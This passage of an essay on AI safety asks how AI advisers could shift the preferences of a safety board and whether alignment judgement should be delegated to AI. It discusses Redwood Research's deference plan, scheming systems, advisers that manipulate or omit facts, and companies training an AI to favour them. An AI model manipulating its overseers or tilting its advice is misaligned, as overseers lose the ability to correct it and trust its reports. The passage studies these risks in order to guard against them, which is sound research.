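The model describes a narrower problem than the board's. It rewards the adviser for approval, whereas an intent-aligned adviser wants to serve the board and would have that incentive only if training had instilled it. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan. Most importantly, it holds the person's wants fixed, and Oberman leaves changing wants to future work. His equation could describe a board that stops checking its adviser's sums, but not one that comes to want a higher limit.

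### Waiting, and asking someone who hasn't read the briefing

Neither a cap nor a reset undoes harm that has already happened. Oberman illustrates this with a world that has a good state and a permanent bad one. If the adviser always pushes towards the bad state and a cap holds its influence at 10% a round, the chance of still being in the good state after 20 rounds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This is a reason to protect irreversible decisions separately, even if the adviser has little influence on any one of them.

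One way is to wait before making a final decision. The shifts in preference that Simon measured had faded within a week or less, so a board that votes again two weeks later may no longer want a limit of fifty. Waiting does little good if the adviser keeps briefing the members every morning, and it wouldn't have helped the head of safety, whose views moved over a year. It can also do harm if the current system is unsafe or the research is urgent.

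Making a decision reversible is often better than postponing it. The board could approve 1,000 tasks a day for one month, after which the approval lapses unless the members vote to renew it. By then they would have new evidence, and human checks would be the default. Some decisions can't be made reversible. For example, a company can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after publishing them.

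The board could also consult people who haven't seen the advice. A colleague who reads the test results but not the briefing can show the members what they might have thought without it. If she asks about an option that was missing from the briefing, the board learns of the omission even if she is wrong about the decision.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who combined the judgements of small groups of people after a debate. When they counted each person's answer separately and gave confident answers more weight, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people deliberated and 62.2% afterwards. But everyone had read the debate, so even their separate answers were not independent of the AI. The result therefore supports collecting members' votes before they talk more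 than it supports bringing in an outsider.

It may be hard to find colleagues who haven't been exposed to the adviser's view. In the Chinese hospital experiment, a chatbot's leaning apparently reached the doctors through their patients. An outsider who uses the same AI for her own work may have absorbed the adviser's view without seeing the briefing.

### How doctors help patients who haven't made up their minds

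Doctors often advise people who have no settled preference, and some of their methods would suit a board. *Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications* notes that patients who share in decisions often struggle to match the available treatments to their goals. More information may not be enough to prevent a harmful choice. The article suggests that doctors could use nudges such as defaults.

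Defaults strongly affect the choices of seriously ill patients, which is a reason to use them carefully. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, Chinese patients with advanced cancer filled in a form about their end-of-life care. When life-extending treatment was already selected, 66.0% kept it. On an equivalent form with nothing selected, 37.2% chose it. The study concludes that the patients had no deep preferences about treatment. That may go too far, because a very ill person could keep the selected answer because they took it for a doctor's recommendation.

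A board could leave every box on its own form blank and make members choose, but the form still wouldn't be neutral. The hospital researchers used two versions with no default, and 58.1% of patients chose life extension on one, compared with 37.2% on the other.

Another approach is to judge a way of presenting risk by whether it leads patients to choices that fit their own values. *Making the “Right” Health Care Decisions* discusses two trials that compared presentations by this standard. Natural frequencies, such as "3 in 1,000", were easy to understand and did well. Relative figures tend to be more persuasive and can bias the choice. An adviser that used natural frequencies would write "3 failures in 1,000 trials, down from 30" instead of "a tenfold improvement".

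This standard is attractive for a board because nobody has to know the correct decision, but the members must have values that someone can record beforehand. They may well be able to say how much they mind concealed errors compared with slower research, even if they can't name a limit on daily incidents. If they can't, there is nothing to compare their choice with. The trials also used hypothetical cases, and real patients face pressures that the volunteers didn't.

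Doctors also have to explain uncertainty to people who must plan around it. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* reviews a study in which cancer patients compared two ways of describing how long someone might live. More of them thought it would be helpful and reassuring to hear a worst, a typical and a best case than to hear a single median figure. The safety board's three failures in 1,000 trials could be presented the same way, as roughly 90 incidents a day at worst, 30 typically and 6 at best. Members could then ask whether they would still approve the model at 90. The patients rated only how helpful the descriptions seemed, though, so their answers don't show that hearing three cases leads to better decisions.

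## Is this a reason not to delegate alignment judgement to AI?

None of these measures fully removes the adviser's influence, so the safety board might consider keeping AI away from alignment questions altogether. The opposite extreme is *delegating alignment judgement*, or letting AI systems decide those questions with little human checking. The line between advice and delegation isn't always clear, because a board that approves whatever its adviser recommends has in effect delegated the decision, even if its members still vote.

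### How urgent is the problem?

Christiano treated value drift as less pressing than getting AI to try to help, mainly because he thought it plausible that social changes over the last few centuries had altered people's values, in ways they wouldn't endorse, more than AI will. His examples, in the comments on Armstrong's post, included new kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion. An aligned AI would at least be trying to keep such effects small. He worried more that AI would give people destructive technologies, or still more powerful AI, before they had learned to handle either.

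Dai doubted that any other technology would compare, since he expects superintelligent AI to mediate most or all conversation between people.

Christiano's comparison is reasonable for society but less so for overseers. Industrialisation changed values over generations, whereas the head of safety's trust in unchecked AI research more than doubled in a year, and she helps decide how to train the next system. Christiano's better argument for his order of priorities is that an AI's philosophical skill is no use to overseers if the AI isn't trying to help them. But developers can't leave values until later, because they have to decide what to train for while they are still learning how to make AI helpful.

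Dai wants an AI that is at least as competent in moral philosophy as in science and persuasion, and preferably more so, to leave a margin of safety. Christiano thinks AI may be better, relative to humans, at tasks with rapid feedback, which suggests that developers won't get such an AI by default. Persuasion offers rapid feedback, since a developer can measure a change of opinion after a ten-minute chat, but moral philosophy doesn't. Another researcher replied to Dai that AI systems might end up with a roughly human mix of abilities, partly because there is plenty of philosophy for them to learn from. Dai agreed that this could happen but thought it risky to rely on.

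Dai also worries that a cautious AI's questions could corrupt its overseers' answers. If the AI is unsure what they want and the world is changing fast, it may have to ask them often. The other researcher suggested that the AI could hold back dangerous questions until it and the overseers had worked out what makes a question dangerous. Dai answered that working this out might require solving hard philosophical problems, and an AI weak in philosophy couldn't help much with those. Overseers who have to decide by a deadline also can't wait for the solution.

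Christiano later moved closer to Dai. In a discussion of *decoupling deliberation from competition*, he said that the loss of value from bad deliberation, meaning bad ways of working out what people want, was comparable in importance to AI alignment. He guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment. He was still more optimistic than Dai and would give the problem lower priority, but by then they disagreed mainly about how much effort it deserves.

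### A plan for deferring to AI

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out a detailed plan for delegation. AI systems would eventually do virtually all the work of building safer successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Redwood considers this very risky and would much prefer more time, but thinks it may be the best option if developers are in a great hurry. It advises them to defer to systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme.

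People would still make the longer-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. The AI systems would remain corrigible to some group of people and would protect that group from manipulation, including by the AI systems they later build.

These systems needn't be perfect at first. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI that is good enough makes its successors wiser and better aligned. This extends Christiano's basin of attraction from corrigibility to good judgement. Redwood tentatively puts the chance of managing the risks above 90%, given a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers. Redwood mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, so the AI in its plan is much like the board's sincere adviser.

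Keeping decisions about values with people has the clear advantage that AI can't simply make them itself, but the people would depend on AI to tell them what was happening. Redwood considers also leaving the highest strategic decisions to people who take advice from AI, and doubts that this would much reduce how good the AI has to be. The same is probably true of decisions about values, since bad advice could lead to bad decisions there too.

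Everyday strategy also involves values. In one of Redwood's examples, an AI lobbies a government, and someone has to decide how persuasive it may be and whether that limit changes if a rival AI, possibly a scheming one, is using extreme persuasion. If the AI decides this, it has partly settled how people may be influenced before they make their longer-run decisions.

Redwood expects the AI systems to help interpret even the rules that protect people's independence. They would refine the unclear cases of corrigibility, for example by working out what manipulation means for systems far more capable than today's. Redwood accepts that this could involve value judgements, which the AI might not make as people would have wished. It hopes the task will still be much easier than working out everything people would want after reflection, and the AI could ask people for help.

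Suppose the safety board's rule says that a briefing must include every fact the members would want. The first adviser reads this as what they would want before reading anything. Its successor notices that members often don't know which facts matter, so it asks what they would want after a good briefing. The next adviser treats its own past briefings as examples of good ones. Each change is sensible, and the board might approve them all. But the adviser may now leave out any fact that its own briefings have led the members not to want.

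### Work that people can check

Some alignment work is much safer to delegate because people can find its mistakes. For this reason, Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating empirical research than conceptual research. People can test their interpretation of one experiment by running another, and they can check some other claims with a mathematical proof, but no result settles a conceptual argument. Safety cases and overall strategies are partly conceptual because somebody has to combine many separate findings into one judgement about risk.

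There is good reason to delegate experiments, because a trial can show that a training method doesn't work even if an adviser overrates it. Carlsmith also expects automated experiments to help with conceptual research by testing ways to supervise it, although he doesn't know how much they will help. He doubts that a huge team of crowd workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. A board judging an argument about what a superintelligent AI should value may be in a similar position.

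Dai has suggested that failure despite real effort could be a more serious problem in such work than lack of effort. People can notice when an AI isn't trying, because it does poorly even on fairly easy tasks. An AI that tries hard but isn't good enough may produce solutions to hard problems that look right to people and to itself.

Deciding what counts as misalignment is different from testing for it. Developers already use AI for testing, since they can compare a model's behaviour with a written standard. But there is no independent standard for checking the written one. The table applies this distinction to concealed errors, which the safety board might want to track.

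| Task | How a mistake would come to light |
|---|---|
| Count how often a model conceals an error | A second count gives a different number |
| Find a training method that reduces the number | The number doesn't fall |
| Argue that the model is now safe enough | Perhaps an accident, but only after the vote |
| Decide what counts as concealing an error | Perhaps only through disagreement between people |

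One defence of delegating even the last task is that people often trust what they can't verify. Scientists, for example, rely on results they have never replicated. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks they can do so because their colleagues are accountable for their work, and that nobody can trust an AI in this sense because it can't be held to account. According to this defence, an AI could still earn enough trust in other ways. It would have to handle cases the rules don't cover, deal with unusual cases predictably, and let people find and correct its mistakes.

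The last condition is the hardest to meet when overseers have no settled view. They can correct an AI's idea of misalignment only if they notice it is wrong. If the AI helped them form their own idea, it may contain the same mistake, which they then won't notice. Predictability doesn't solve this, because an AI can be biased in a predictable way.

### Choosing the criteria for later systems

An unsettled view probably does the most harm when overseers choose the criteria for judging and training later systems. Suppose the safety board has to compare two models by a single score, and the lower score wins. The board counts each ordinary mistake as one point and must decide how many points to give a concealed error.

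| Model | Ordinary mistakes in 1,000 tasks | Concealed errors in 1,000 tasks | Total at 3 points per concealed error | Total at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 8 | 22 |

Model B wins if a concealed error counts for fewer than 5 points, and model A wins if it counts for more. The members have never compared the two kinds of fault. The adviser could accurately call concealed errors either "unreported mistakes" or "deception", and the members might settle on about 3 points if they read the first term but 10 if they read the second.

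Suppose they settle on 3 points. The developers choose model B and use the same points to train its successor. Every test then shows the total falling. That could happen even if 10 points would have been the better choice, because the tests use the score to measure performance and don't check whether the score is right. When the board asks a year later whether to revise the points, its adviser is a descendant of model B.

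A bad limit on daily incidents can also do serious damage, but the board can review it when new evidence comes in. A bad criterion is harder to correct because it also affects what the new evidence seems to show. Under Chen and colleagues' division of labour, people choose the benchmarks and AI finds methods that do well on them. This rightly leaves the choice of criterion to people, but it helps less if they ask an AI which benchmarks to choose.

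Redwood Research notes a similar risk, that developers who keep adjusting an AI to satisfy human judges may end up with one that copies the judges' errors. Developers can look for this by training an AI under deliberately weak oversight and then evaluating it under better oversight. If it does much worse than expected, it has probably learned to satisfy the weak overseers instead of doing the task well. This test could reveal that hurried reviewers were missing concealed errors, but not how many points a concealed error deserves, unless somebody had already decided whose judgement counted as better.

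Overseers therefore have good reason to leave the choice of criteria to humans, and to form at least a rough view of what the criteria should be before they ask an AI. They have much less reason to do all the testing themselves.

### Compared with human advisers

Refusing AI advice wouldn't leave the board free from influence. A head of research who wants to launch a model can also open a presentation with "a tenfold improvement". Members may hesitate to disappoint a colleague they see every day, or an employer who decides their promotion. If a deadline arrives before they have made up their minds, the default takes effect. The persuasion experiments compared AI mostly with debaters, canvassers and members of the public, so they don't show whether an AI adviser would distort a board's judgement more than its colleagues do.

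Refusing to delegate also has drawbacks. Carlsmith fears that AI will greatly speed up work on more capable systems while safety still depends on people, who are few and slow. Unless developers hold back a great deal, those people will probably run out of time. This is mainly an argument for using AI in research, and a board could accept it while refusing advice about values. But its members would still need someone to explain thousands of automated experiments, and few people would have time to read them all.

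Some people object to deferring to AI because they think alignment researchers disagree so much that an AI is unlikely to judge these questions well. Redwood Research replies that human researchers doing the work would have exactly the same problem. It thinks an AI that reasoned about as well as Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably be good enough, even though these four disagree a great deal. This is a fair answer if the alternative is to rely on human researchers.

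An AI adviser has no career or shares to protect, but the company that trains it has a reputation and a business to protect. Redwood points out that a well-informed and honest AI might tell a company's staff that the company was being reckless, which gives the company a reason to train it not to. An adviser could then favour that company as much as an ambitious executive would, while appearing to have nothing to gain.

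### Shared errors, speed and testing

AI influence is more dangerous when every copy leans the same way. Suppose five advisers each estimate a model's safety on a scale from 0 to 100, with a typical error of 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average of the five has a typical error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is

10 × √(0.8 + 0.2/5) ≈ 9.2

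Five such advisers are hardly better than one, and a thousand of them would still leave an error of about 8.9 points.

Advisers with different leanings could do much better. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which a person consults several AI systems, none of which fully shares the person's aims. If some blend of the systems' aims comes close to the person's own, competition between them can serve the person about as well as a perfectly aligned AI would. That condition is easier to meet when the systems are more varied. In the scoring example, advisers who would give a concealed error 2, 6 and 12 points could together serve a board that favours 10, but advisers who favour 2, 3 and 4 couldn't, because no blend of their aims reaches 10. The result also assumes that the person has definite aims, so it is less useful to a board that hasn't chosen a number.

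Speed makes errors harder to catch. Redwood Research imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of AI copies working at perhaps 50 times human speed. If the board took two weeks to reflect, each copy would do nearly two years' work in that time. By the time the members questioned an early assumption, a great deal might already depend on it.

Developers can test an AI adviser in ways they can't test a person. They can give fresh copies of the adviser the same facts in a different order and see whether its recommendation changes. They can also withhold information about past events and check how well different ways of reasoning would have predicted those events. Few people leave enough predictions for anyone to judge their reasoning this way. If the adviser gives too much weight to considerations that come with numbers, developers can try to correct the fault in every copy at once, whereas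 a company would have to retrain its human advisers one by one.

This advantage is greatest for forecasts and other questions whose answers can be checked, because developers can see whether a correction has helped. They could also make the adviser less sensitive to the order of the facts without knowing which recommendation is right. But if the adviser recommends 3 points for a concealed error whatever the order of the facts, these tests give developers no reason to change it.
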